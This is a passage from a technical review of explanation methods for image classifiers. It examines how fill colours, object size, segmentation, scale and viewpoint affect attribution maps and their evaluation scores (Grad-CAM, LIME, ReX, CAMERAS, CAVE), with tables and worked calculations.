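Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show how strong this effect can be. They look for a minimal sufficient pixel set, a group of pixels that preserves the predicted class when all other pixels are replaced with a fill colour, and that cannot be reduced further without changing the class. They computed such sets for EfficientNet-V2 on a photograph of an ibex, using several fill colours. The network classified every resulting picture as an ibex, but none of the sets included any part of the animal. The same happened with a platypus.

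The network does give the label "ibex" to a few patches of scenery on a uniform colour, so these explanations are not false, although they look absurd. They do not show why the network gave that label to the original photograph, which did not have the uniform colour.

Chanchal and colleagues measured how much the sets change with the fill. They used 150 pictures from each of three photograph collections and four fills: the lowest, highest and average pixel values, and zero. They ranked the pixels by importance using Grad-CAM, LIME and ReX, the method that Chockler and colleagues describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Overlap here means the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no shared pixels.

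The table shows the results for ImageNet. "AD" stands for activation-deactivation, the paper's alternative to fill colours. The overlaps are averages over several confidence thresholds. The sizes are the shares of the picture covered by sets that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence.

| Method | Network | Overlap between fills | Overlap of AD with fills | Size with fills | Size with AD |
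|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 11–22% | 24% |
| ReX | EfficientNet-V2 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 17–19% | 27% |
| ReX | RegNetY | 0.56 | 0.23 | 6–10% | 16% |
| LIME | ResNet-50 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 14–38% | 26% |
| LIME | EfficientNet-V2 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 18–31% | 33% |
| LIME | RegNetY | 0.63 | 0.42 | 7–25% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 28–51% | 51% |
| Grad-CAM | EfficientNet-V2 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 17–20% | 29% |
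| Grad-CAM | RegNetY | 0.80 | 0.43 | 10–13% | 28% |

For each network, ReX was the most sensitive to the fill colour and Grad-CAM the least. This makes sense, because Grad-CAM computes its map without hiding anything, so the fill affects only how many of the highest-ranked pixels the network needs to keep its label. With ReX and LIME, the fill also affects the ranking. No single colour was best for every network and collection, so a standard fill would not solve the problem.

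### Switching off activations instead of pixels

To hide part of an image, activation-deactivation passes a mask through the network's layers along with the activations. After each convolution, it calculates what share of the filter's window was visible at each position. Where that share is at or below a threshold τ, it sets the activation to zero before the next convolution.

For example, suppose a filter three pixels wide passes over a row of pixels with the mask 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 means visible. At the third, fourth and fifth positions, the visible share is 2/3, 1/3 and 0. All the experiments set the threshold τ to 0, which switches off only positions with a share of 0. The fourth position therefore stays active although its own pixel is hidden. Chanchal and colleagues call this leakage, and it is worst when the mask consists of many scattered pixels. A higher threshold reduces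 leakage but also switches off positions that are partly visible.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original when nothing is hidden, and point out that LayerMask, an earlier method with the same aim, offers no such guarantee. However, the method still fills hidden positions with a value, zero. After a rectifier, zero means that a feature is absent, which makes it a more natural choice than a colour, but the border between active and inactive positions still traces the shape of the mask. The method therefore removes the colour of the fill but not necessarily the outline.

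To compare explanations, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each pixel set onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and counted how often the network kept the original class. A set that succeeds on 70 of them has a robustness of 0.7. They report that activation-deactivation was 30 to 40% more robust on average than the other approaches. Its advantage was clearest for RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2 with ReX, and it was consistently the best option with Grad-CAM.

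Some of this advantage may come from the size of the sets. In seven of the nine rows of the table, activation-deactivation produced larger sets than at least three of the four fills, and a larger piece of the object is easier to recognise on any background. For Grad-CAM and RegNetY on PASCAL-VOC, one of the other collections, the activation-deactivation sets covered 44% of the picture, compared with 2 to 3% for the fills. Chanchal and colleagues discount the good results of one version of LayerMask in another test because its sets were so large. A fair comparison would add pixels to the smaller sets, in order of importance, until all sets were the same size.

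Robustness was much lower when the new background was a photograph of another class. Even pixel sets that had kept 90% of the original confidence preserved the label on only about 20% of these backgrounds. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a few pixels are enough to decide the class on a plain colour because it gives the network no strong alternative. A photograph already contains evidence for something else, so the same pixels are often not enough in a real scene.

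## How object size affects attribution maps

Tětková and Hansen's scaling test changed an object's width by at most 11%. Object size varies far more in ordinary photographs, where a dog may fill one frame and take up a fiftieth of another. Some of the difference between the attribution maps of two such photographs comes from the network, whose fixed-size filters respond differently to a large dog and a small one. But most explanation methods also use a unit, such as a grid cell, an occluding square or a superpixel, that does not grow or shrink with the object.

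### Small objects on a 7-by-7 grid

For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM computes 49 scores, one for each cell of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a small bird exactly fills one cell away from the edge of the picture, and that cell scores 1 while all the others score 0. Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, so scores change linearly between the centres of neighbouring cells. Along a row through the middle of the bird, the score falls from 1 at the bird's centre to 0 at the centres of the cells on either side, 32 pixels away.

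The scores in this row add up to 32. Inside the bird's cell they fall from 1 to 0.5 and average 0.75, so the cell's 32 pixels account for 24 of that total, or 75%. The same share applies vertically, so 0.75² ≈ 56% of the whole map's total score falls on the bird. The other 44% falls on the background, where the grid had no score.

If a square object fills n by n cells, all equally active, the share of attribution that falls on the object is ((n − 0.25)/n)². That is 84% for 3 by 3 cells and 90% for 5 by 5. For an object half as wide as a cell and centered in it, the share is only 19%.

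The object's position also matters. If the 32-pixel bird moves 16 pixels right and 16 down, it covers a quarter of each of four cells. If those cells have equal scores, only 25% of the map's attribution lies on the bird.

### Maps from several input sizes

A larger input picture gives a finer grid. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, enlarge the picture in seven steps to about 1,000 pixels a side and discard any copy that gets a different label. At the largest size, a cell of ResNet-50's last grid covers only about 7 pixels of the original picture. For each copy they take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the gradients at each position, and enlarge both to the original picture's size. They then average each over the copies and compute

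map = ReLU(Σₖ Wₖ × Aₖ),

where Aₖ is the averaged k-th feature map, Wₖ holds the averaged gradients, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Grad-CAM would replace Wₖ with a single number.

In ResNet-50, keeping the separate gradients changes nothing, because the gradient of the class score is the same at every position of a feature map. CAMERAS then amounts to averaging the activation maps of all the copies before setting negative values to zero. Any improvement for this network must come from the larger copies.

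*SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022) combines attribution maps from several sizes of the same picture and works with any attribution method. It resizes the picture to as many as 12 sizes, from 224 to 928 pixels on the shorter side, and cuts each version into squares 224 pixels wide. At the largest size, a square covers a region about 54 pixels wide in a 224-pixel original, so a small bird can fill the network's whole input. *SESS* computes a map for each square, returns it to its original position, weights it by the square's class score and averages the results. To save time, it can skip the squares with the lowest class scores. In one example this reduced 303 squares to four, all on the object.

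A map fused from several input sizes may not explain the network's score for the original picture. *Mixed-UNet* (2022) also fuses such maps, because resizing a picture does not simply resize its activation map. Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger copies can only make the map more accurate, but this assumes that all the copies approximate the same underlying map. A network may recognise a car by its outline in the original picture and by its wheel nuts in the enlarged one. The fused map would then mark the wheel nuts, although they had no effect on the original score. CAMERAS checks only that the label stays the same, and SESS doesn't require this.

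Insertion and deletion tests on the original picture partly protect against this error. Tursun and colleagues ran them on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with Grad-CAM as the underlying method. Both scores improved as they added sizes, with little further gain after five. However, ImageNet objects usually fill much of the frame, so these results provide little evidence about small objects, where the method is most needed.

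Another approach gets the detail from earlier layers, whose grids are finer. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines their feature maps step by step with enlarged class-specific maps from the last layers. This avoids changing the input, but early layers respond to edges and textures of every class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, identifies a recurring weakness of high-resolution methods: they amplify noise when the map is only weakly linked to the class. A sharp outline around a small object may therefore reflect edges in the image rather than the features the network used to choose the label.

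### The pointing game and other localization scores

Jalwana and colleagues tested CAMERAS mainly with the pointing game, which computes a map for every class present in a picture and checks whether the map's highest point lies on an object of that class. The table shows the share of hits for ResNet-50 on the PASCAL VOC and COCO photograph collections. "Difficult" is a subset of harder pictures defined by the game's inventors.

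| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Deconvolution | 68.6% | 44.7% | 30.0% | 21.9% |
| Gradient | 72.3% | 56.8% | 35.0% | 29.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.2% | 59.4% | 42.1% | 35.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4% | 82.3% | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| CAMERAS | 94.2% | 88.8% | 69.9% | 66.4% |

The first row shows the result of always pointing at the middle of the picture, which requires no network. This succeeds in 69.6% of cases on VOC, slightly more often than deconvolution. A random point would hit an object with a probability equal to the object's share of the picture.

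The centre baseline's lower score on the difficult pictures means that their objects are smaller, further from the middle or both. This could explain most of the drop for the better methods. On VOC, Grad-CAM closes 68% of the gap between the centre's score and a perfect score for all pictures, and 69% for the difficult ones. CAMERAS closes 81% in both cases. On COCO, Grad-CAM closes 41% and CAMERAS 58%, both for all pictures and for the difficult ones. This correction is rough because it treats every hit in the middle as luck, but it gives no sign that either method does worse on the difficult pictures.

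CAMERAS gained much less on VGG16. It scored 86.2% on VOC and 55.4% on COCO, compared with 86.6% and 54.2% for Grad-CAM. Jalwana and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet's better performance as a classifier. Grid size may also matter, because VGG16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions for a 224-pixel picture, which leaves less room for improvement.

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map, so the map for the bird that fills one Grad-CAM cell counts as a hit, although 44% of it lies outside the bird. The overlap score that Moayeri and colleagues used, which counts only the part of the map above half of its maximum, also depends on object size. For the one-cell bird, that part lies entirely on the bird but covers only 61% of it, so the score is 0.61. For an object of 5 by 5 active cells, the same calculation gives 0.98. Both grids are perfect, but the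 enlargement rounds off the corners of a small block much more than those of a large one. Some of the variation between classes that Moayeri and colleagues found may therefore come from differences in typical object size.

Jalwana and colleagues also propose a score that is higher for compact maps. They multiply the picture by the map, record the network's probability for the right label and divide it by the map's average value. With ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM scored 2.33. This score has the opposite bias, because it favors small objects. If a map is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and the network still gives the right label a probability of 1, the score is 2 when the object fills half the picture and 20 when it fills a twentieth.

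### Equal shares for small and large objects

*Lost in Context* measures the share of attribution that falls on the background, and this measure needs the same caution. Adhikari and Mopuri compared ImageNet-9 pictures in which the object fills 30 to 50% of the frame with pictures in which it fills less than 20%. The background's share was similar in both groups, although they had expected the background to matter more around small objects. They conclude that object size has little effect on how a network uses the background.

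Two maps can give the background the same share of attribution but differ in how strongly they focus on the object. Suppose the background's share is 0.4 in both maps, which leaves 0.6 for the object. An object that fills 40% of the picture then gets 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much attribution as it would in a uniform map, while one that fills 15% gets 0.6/0.15 = 4 times as much.

This ratio isn't neutral either, because its highest possible value is 2.5 for the larger object and 6.7 for the smaller one. A fairer measure is

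(object share − object area) / (1 − object area),

with the area as a fraction of the picture. It is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map entirely on the object. In the example it is 0.33 for the larger object and 0.53 for the smaller one, so the map is still more focused on the smaller one. If the question is how much of the total evidence comes from the background, the plain share is the right measure, and Adhikari and Mopuri's conclusion may well hold. Their result does not show that the average background pixel matters equally in both groups.

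It is also weak evidence against the idea that coarse grids caused the high background shares found on black backgrounds. A square of 3 by 3 cells fills 18% of the picture and one of 4 by 4 cells fills 33%, so they belong to different size groups. By the formula above, enlargement puts 16% of the map outside the smaller square and 12% outside the larger one, a difference of four percentage points that would be easy to miss. Even so, enlargement alone doesn't explain background shares above 30%, although a dog's legs and tail give it more edge than a square of the same area.

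The two groups also contain different photographs, perhaps with different kinds of object. Measuring the effect of size alone would require pasting the same object at several sizes onto the same background.

### Occluding squares and superpixels

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the size of a single object by placing a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on one blank 224 by 224 pixel image and a ball 84 pixels wide on another. The classifier gave "tennis ball" a probability above 98% for both images. They then made occlusion maps using squares 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

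The three smallest squares produced blank maps for the large ball. A 29-pixel square hides at most 15% of that ball, and the network could still recognise it from the rest. The blank maps show only that no single small piece of the ball was necessary for the label. The label must still have depended on the ball, because nothing else was in the picture.

For the small ball, the marked area grew as the square did and became larger than the ball itself. A 53-pixel square completely covers a 19-pixel ball at 53 − 19 + 1 = 35 positions in each direction and touches it at 53 + 19 − 1 = 71. If the map records each drop in probability at the centre of the square, the marked area will be between 35 and 71 pixels wide. Moving the camera closer can therefore change the map from an oversized blob to a blank, even though the network still uses the ball. Enlarging the square along with the ball would avoid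 this, but requires knowing the object's size or trying several square sizes.

Bansal and colleagues also tested 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Changing the square's size within the same range of 5 to 53 pixels altered the maps more than changing the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad. When the size changed by only one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, the maps looked almost the same, but their localization scores varied by about 10% of the average.

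LIME's superpixels cause a similar problem. If LIME divides a 224×224-pixel picture into 50 superpixels, they average about 1,000 pixels each, roughly the area of one Grad-CAM cell. A small object may then share a superpixel with its surroundings, unless its colour sets it apart. Large objects cause fewer problems for LIME than for occlusion, because LIME hides many superpixels at once and sometimes removes most of the object. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, changing the number of superpixels made insertion scores vary 130 times as much as changing the random seed did.

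Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared 49 square segments with 49 superpixels. They hid segments with masks that faded towards the edges. They then either gave all pixels in a segment the same score or gave each pixel an average of nearby segments' scores, weighted by how strongly each segment's mask had hidden that pixel. To measure explanation quality, they removed pixels step by step, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. They subtracted the class probability in the second case from that in the first and averaged the difference over all steps, so a higher value is better.

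With LIME's formula, square segments scored 15.0% when each segment had one attribution value and 16.8% when each pixel had its own. Superpixels scored 17.4% and 18.2%, respectively. Switching from LIME's formula to SHAP's or RISE's usually made less difference than switching from squares to superpixels. Much of the apparent difference between methods may therefore come from their default segments.

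These are averages over 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, and the study did not vary object size. Smoothing may help less with small objects, because it spreads part of a segment's score across the segment's border, much as enlarging a Grad-CAM map does. The test could hardly detect this, because it removed about 11% of the pixels at each step, and an object smaller than that can disappear in a single step.

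Finer segments would help with small objects, but LIME must estimate a weight for each segment, and halving the width of a square segment turns 49 segments into 196. Even with 49 segments and random sampling, LIME scored only 6.8% with 50 runs of the network, compared with 24.1% with 400.

### Minimal pixel sets in different architectures

ReX, described by Chockler and colleagues, does not fix a segment size in advance. It divides the image at random into four parts and tests which combinations of parts preserve the label when a fixed value replaces the rest. It then subdivides the parts in the successful combinations. ReX repeats the whole process from other random divisions, 20 times by default, and uses the results to rank the pixels. It adds pixels according to this ranking until the classifier returns the original label. The added pixels form an approximately minimal set sufficient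 for that label.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) computed these sets for 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 15 networks, three from each of five architectures. The table shows the range of averages within each group. ViT and EVA are transformers, and the others are convolutional.

| Architecture | Average share of the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
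| Inception | 23–25% | 80–84% |
| ResNet-152 | 13–14% | 83–84% |
| ViT | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| EVA | 5–7% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% | 88–89% |

The sets also lay in different places. For pictures that the best network of each architecture classified correctly, the average Dice overlap between the ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt sets was 0.16. Different sizes alone don't explain such a low value, because a set covering 6.5% of the picture that lay entirely inside one covering 14.4% would have an overlap of 0.62.

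Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting. They also point out that a network must keep its label on very unnatural images to produce a small set, so set size measures tolerance of blanked-out images as well as how little of the object the network needs. Inception may use no more of the object than ConvNeXt does, but its label may change sooner when a uniform value surrounds the object.

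The shares are percentages of the whole picture, so a set that covers 5% of the picture could be an eighth of an object that fills 40% of it, or a third of one that fills 15%. These results therefore do not show which architecture needs more of an object as the object gets smaller. Testing that would require resizing the same object and reporting each set as a share of the object's mask.

### Coarse and fine detail

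"Scale" can also mean the size of the details that a network uses, from small ones like fur to larger ones like the outline of a leg. In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) measure this with a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into layers by size of detail and records where each detail is. The finest layer contains details of 1 to 2 pixels, the next those of 2 to 4 pixels, and so on.

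Their method weakens random parts of this transform, turns the result back into a picture and records the class probability. To find the importance of one part, they change only that part's setting and compare the probabilities before and after:

importance = average of (probability before − probability after)² / (2 × variance of the probability).

The total Sobol index of a part of the image is the share of the variation in the output that involves that part, alone or in combination with others. Because the index is calculated from squared differences in the output, it doesn't show whether the part counts for or against the class.

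Kasmi and colleagues found that in a photograph of a fox, the ear mattered at several scales, from the fur inside it (1 to 2 pixels) to its shape (2 to 4 pixels). The hind leg mattered only for its overall shape (4 to 8 pixels). An ordinary attribution map would mark both places without showing this difference. They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes or image corruption relied more on coarse detail than ordinarily trained networks did.

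A faithfulness test on 100 pictures measured how well importance scores correlate with falls in probability. For ResNet-50, the method scored 0.191 and integrated gradients scored 0.112. The method's score fell to −0.037 when Kasmi and colleagues merged the levels into an ordinary map of positions, so its advantage came from separating the levels.

Detail size and object size are different, since a network can recognise a large fox by its fine fur or a small one by its outline. But doubling the size of the fox also doubles the size of its details, so fur that was 1 to 2 pixels wide becomes 2 to 4 pixels wide. If the network still relies on the same fur, the importance should move up one level, to 2 to 4 pixels. If the importance stays at 1 to 2 pixels, the network has probably switched to finer details that were too small to appear in the original picture.

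## Seeing the object from another side

When the camera moves from the side of a car to the front, the doors disappear and the headlights come into view, so the equivariance test for rotated pictures no longer applies.

### How much surface two views share

A distant camera sees half of a ball's surface. If the ball turns by t degrees about a vertical axis, the old and new visible halves overlap in a wedge that spans 180 − t of the 180 degrees that each half covers. The share of the visible surface that stays in view is therefore

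1 − t/180,

which is two thirds at 60 degrees, half at 90 and nothing at 180. Other shapes lose their surface less evenly. A camera directly in front of a box sees only one face, a slight turn brings a whole new side into view, and after 90 degrees the first face has gone.

Researchers can compare two attribution maps point by point only on the part of the object visible in both views, and only if they know which pixels show the same point. To match the pixels, they need a 3D model with known camera positions or some other source. *PointX* (2026), which estimates the colour and orientation of surfaces, uses laser scans of the photographed scenes. Its evaluation projects each pixel of one view into the other and keeps the pair only if the point is visible there, according to the depth recorded at that position. The same procedure would work for attribution maps.

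Matching points by a network's own features is riskier, because a wrong match would look like an unstable explanation. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) found that features from the image generator Stable Diffusion matched points accurately between views from similar angles but made systematic errors when the angles were very different.

Even with perfect correspondences, it is not obvious what an unchanged map should look like. A patch in the middle of the ball covers half as many pixels after the ball turns 60 degrees, because cos 60° = 0.5. The patch's total score therefore halves if each pixel keeps its score, and the score per pixel has to double for the total to stay the same.

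Outlines cause more trouble because they run along different points of an object's surface in each view. If the ball is plain white, turning it leaves the picture exactly the same, so any deterministic method returns the same map. If the network recognises the ball by its round outline, a map that marks the outline is correct in both pictures, but a comparison by surface points would find that the importance had moved. Attribution should follow the surface if the network relies on a wheel or a printed logo, but not if it relies on a silhouette.

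### What a change of pose does to the network

Researchers first studied pose with objects on turntables. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs*, photographed toy vehicles at eight turntable positions with eleven cameras on an arch, varying the lighting, focus and background. They passed pictures of boats, buses, tanks and UFOs through AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and trained simple classifiers on its activations. Classifiers trained on the last convolutional stage and on a later, fully connected layer identified the kind of vehicle about equally well. Those trained on the convolutional stage were better at identifying the turntable position, camera and lighting, so the later layers had discarded some information about viewpoint.

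Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, so its map can change with the viewpoint even when later layers even out the difference. After its convolutions, ResNet-50 has only an averaging step and the layer that computes class scores, so the AlexNet result may not apply to it.

*Strike (with) a Pose* tested whether a classifier still labels an object correctly when its pose changes. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of renderings of 30 upright objects, each shown from all the way round in 30-degree steps and at three distances. When rotation, position and distance were random, the median accuracy per object was only 3.09%. The random poses include upside-down buses and objects far from the camera, so this figure does not describe accuracy on ordinary photographs. The 83% is probably slightly too high as well, because the researchers chose the 30 objects partly by how well the network recognised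 them.

Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4% also fooled ResNet-50. That is only slightly more than the roughly 97% of random poses that would fool ResNet-50 if it fails about as often as Inception-v3. Accuracy across all poses was much higher for ball-like objects, as expected for shapes that look similar from every side.

Some viewpoints are much more troublesome than others. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how abruptly a network's features change as the camera moves. Their score for a view v is

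instability(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over neighbouring views u,

where f(v) is the feature vector and d is one minus the cosine similarity. They labelled the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable. One of their two collections shows 8,200 household objects from 72 angles each, five degrees apart. A side table had no unstable views, while a painting had two, both with the camera looking at it edge-on.

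Michalkiewicz and colleagues call such views accidental, because the camera's position happens to hide the object's shape. Other unstable views are rare in the training data. The researchers compared nine models, of which only ConvNeXt was convolutional. For each pair of models, they measured agreement by dividing the number of views that both put in a category by the number that at least one did. The average agreement was 0.52 for accidental views but only 0.12 for rare ones. Edge-on views therefore cause trouble for many networks, but the rare views that cause trouble vary much more from one network to another.

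Accuracy also fell. On videos of everyday objects, a transformer version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, was 78.6% accurate for stable views, 68.5% for rare ones and 48.4% for accidental ones.

A good attribution map should sometimes change abruptly as the viewpoint changes. A network may recognise a painting from the front by what is painted on it, but only a thin strip is visible edge-on. A test that averages over all angles would penalise a method for following that change. Plotting the change in the map against the change in the features at each five-degree step would be more informative. A large change in the map would be more suspect if the features barely changed.

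With a 3D model, one can also test directly whether the classifier relies on the wheels, by rendering the car with and without them from the side and from the front. Hesse and colleagues did something similar when they redrew birds without a tail.

### Concepts tied to the surface

A classifier can also link its features to the object's surface during training. Pham, Jesslen and colleagues do this with CAVE, which they introduced in *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), an earlier version of *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2026).

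CAVE builds on NOVUM, a classifier that represents each class by a simple solid, such as a box, with about 1,130 points spread over its surface, each with a feature vector. A ResNet-50 with extra layers that restore fine detail turns a 640 by 800 pixel picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for every 8 by 8 pixels. During training, the object's pose determines where each visible surface point falls in the picture. Training makes the point's vector more similar to the network's vector at that position and less similar to the vectors of distant points on the object, other classes and the background. After training, the vector of a point on the front wheel should match the front wheel from every viewpoint where it is visible.

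CAVE replaces the box with an ellipsoid. After training, it sorts each class's surface vectors into 20 groups of similar vectors and keeps only the average of each group. These averages are its concepts. The score of a class is

S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (fᵢ · hⱼ),

where fᵢ is the feature vector at grid position i and hⱼ is the class's j-th concept. All vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity.

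After training, the formula doesn't need the object's pose. It also ignores where the matches occur, so only the convolutional features can encode that a car's wheels are below its roof. A concept can cover separate patches of an object's surface because the grouping uses feature vectors rather than positions. For boats, one concept marked the stern in some photographs and both ends of the hull in others. This would be an error only if the concept were meant to represent the stern rather than the end of a hull.

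To show where a concept appears in a photograph, Pham and colleagues adapt LRP. Ordinary LRP has no proper rule for two steps in this network, the joining of feature maps from different layers and the matching of features with concepts, and it loses or misdirects relevance there. For the matching step, the new rule gives channel c of the feature vector the share

fᵢ(c) × h(c) / (fᵢ · h)

of the relevance at position i, where h is the matched concept. The shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same.

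### Scoring consistency on a 3D mesh

Pham and colleagues compare maps on a mesh, a 3D model made of triangles, with one mesh for each class. The object's pose determines which triangle each pixel shows. They add up a concept's positive attribution on each triangle and compute the 3D consistency score

3D-C = 1 − (1/2n²) × Σ over pairs x ≠ x′ of Σ_q |m_q(x) − m_q(x′)|,

where n is the number of pictures that contain the concept and m_q(x) is the attribution on triangle q in picture x. Each map is scaled to a total of 1. If one picture has 0.7 of the attribution on the front wheel and 0.3 on the frame, and another has 0.4 and 0.6 on the same triangles, the differences add up to 0.6, and this pair overlaps by 0.7.

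The formula compares whole surfaces, including parts visible in only one picture. If a map gives every pixel of the ball the same score, the overlap on the surface after a turn of t degrees is 1 − sin(t/2), which is 0.5 at 60 degrees. Part of the loss comes from surface that has turned out of view and part from surface that now covers fewer or more pixels. Averaged over all turns from 0 to 180 degrees, the overlap is 0.36. The effect is smaller for small concepts, because a picture in which the car's door is out of sight should not contain the door concept at all. But a low overlap can still come from the geometry alone.

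The pairs also consist of different photographs, usually of different cars, projected onto the same mesh. The score therefore combines the effects of viewpoint, shape and background, and does not isolate the effect of turning a single object.

The next table shows the scores of the concept methods. Pascal3D+ has 12 classes and ImageNet3D has 189 usable ones. "Occluded" is Pascal3D+ with parts of the objects covered, and OOD-CV contains unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings and weather. CRAFT, ICE, MCD and PCX extract concepts from a trained network, here NOVUM. The five methods listed after them build concepts or typical image patches into the classifier.

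| Method | Pascal3D+ | ImageNet3D | Occluded | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ICE | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| MCD | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| PCX | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| LF-CBM | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| TesNet | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| PIP-Net | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MGProto | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
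| CAVE, estimated poses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CAVE, annotated poses | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

CAVE performs best in every test, but its comparison with the five built-in methods is uneven. At least four of them used images of 224 by 224 pixels, so their maps were probably much coarser. The comparison with CRAFT and ICE is fairer because both were applied to NOVUM, which used the same image size as CAVE and had annotated poses.

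Much of CAVE's lead, even over CRAFT and ICE, may come from how it draws its maps. When Pham and colleagues kept CAVE's concepts but drew them with ordinary LRP, the score on Pascal3D+ fell from 0.40 to 0.29, almost the same as for the other two methods. With Grad-CAM it fell to 0.27.

### Unusual poses and other shifts

For OOD-CV, Pham and colleagues report CAVE's results separately for each kind of change, with estimated poses in training.

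| What is unusual | Accuracy | 3D-C |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 72.8% | 0.227 |
| Weather | 77.6% | 0.234 |
| Shape | 81.2% | 0.239 |
| Surroundings | 83.0% | 0.236 |
| Texture | 83.3% | 0.238 |

They conclude that pose reduced both accuracy and consistency the most. The loss of accuracy is clear, but the gap in consistency (3D-C) is not, because it is at most 0.012 and the pose score had a standard deviation of 0.018 across ten training runs.

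Unusual poses make up only 8% of the collection, or about 210 pictures. The formula divides by n² although there are only n(n − 1) pairs, so n maps with no overlap still score 1/n. This hardly matters with hundreds of pictures, but the accuracy for dining tables in unusual poses was exactly 33.33% in every run, which suggests that there were very few such pictures.

The fall from 0.40 on Pascal3D+ to 0.24 on OOD-CV is also partly due to a difference in classes. OOD-CV has no bottles or TV monitors, which have the highest scores on Pascal3D+ (0.69 and 0.80). Without them, the Pascal3D+ average is 0.34. Monitors probably score well because people photograph them mostly from the front, so the same surface is nearly always visible.

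Covering part of the picture had a larger effect. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with 20 to 40% covered to 52.7% with 60 to 80% covered, and 3D-C fell from 0.29 to 0.20. The 0.20 figure may be too favourable, because four classes had no consistent concepts at that level and their entries are blank.

CAVE still needs a pose for every training picture, but a separate model, Orient-Anything, can now estimate it from the picture, so people don't have to supply it. Its estimate of the direction around the object was within 30 degrees of the annotation for 94% of training pictures on Pascal3D+, but for only 48% on ImageNet3D. Using these estimates instead of the annotations still reduced CAVE's accuracy on ImageNet3D only from 88.5% to 84.6%.

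Many of the errors involve symmetrical objects, such as tables and boats. If the estimate swaps the two ends of a boat, a concept for one end may respond to the other, but the label stays "boat". Such errors can therefore make the concepts less consistent without reducing accuracy. CAVE also assumes one fixed shape per class, which suits cars better than people, whose bodies bend.

### Attribution methods across views

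Few published studies appear to score attribution maps across different views of an object. Pham and colleagues do this for six ways of drawing CAVE's concepts. Coverage is the share of attribution that falls on the object.

| Method | Coverage | 3D-C, Pascal3D+ | 3D-C, occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted LRP | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
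| SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary LRP | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Every row uses the same classifier and concepts, so the differences come from the attribution methods. But a higher score does not mean a more faithful map. Guided backpropagation scores fairly well here, even though it tends to trace an object's edges whether or not the network uses them. Ordinary LRP scores low because it lacks rules for CAVE's unusual layers, so its score is little evidence of how LRP performs on a standard ResNet-50.

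As written, the 3D-C formula gives higher scores to maps with more attribution on the background, because background pixels fall on no triangle and add nothing to the differences. Grad-CAM puts about 53% of its attribution outside the object, which should guarantee a score of roughly 0.53, but its published score is 0.27. The software probably rescales the attribution that lands on the mesh. If so, the background has no effect on 3D-C, and a map with only 1% of its attribution on the object could still get a perfect score.

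In-plane rotation scores cannot replace the missing evidence, since a map can rotate perfectly with the image and still change without good reason when the object turns and a part such as a door is hidden. The 3D models that Galella and colleagues assembled would allow a direct test on ordinary convolutional networks. The test would turn a single object in small steps, compute every map for the same class and compare only the mesh triangles visible in both views. Rendering the object again with individual parts removed would show which changes in the maps match changes in the network's evidence.

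## Explanations for different object classes

Asking for the "cat" map of a photograph instead of the "dog" map changes only the score that the method explains, while the picture and the network stay the same. Class can also matter across a collection of images, if maps are reliable for aeroplanes but poor for snorkels. The breadth of the label may matter too, since the features that separate a dog from a cat may differ from those that separate two kinds of terrier.

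### Four pictures in one grid

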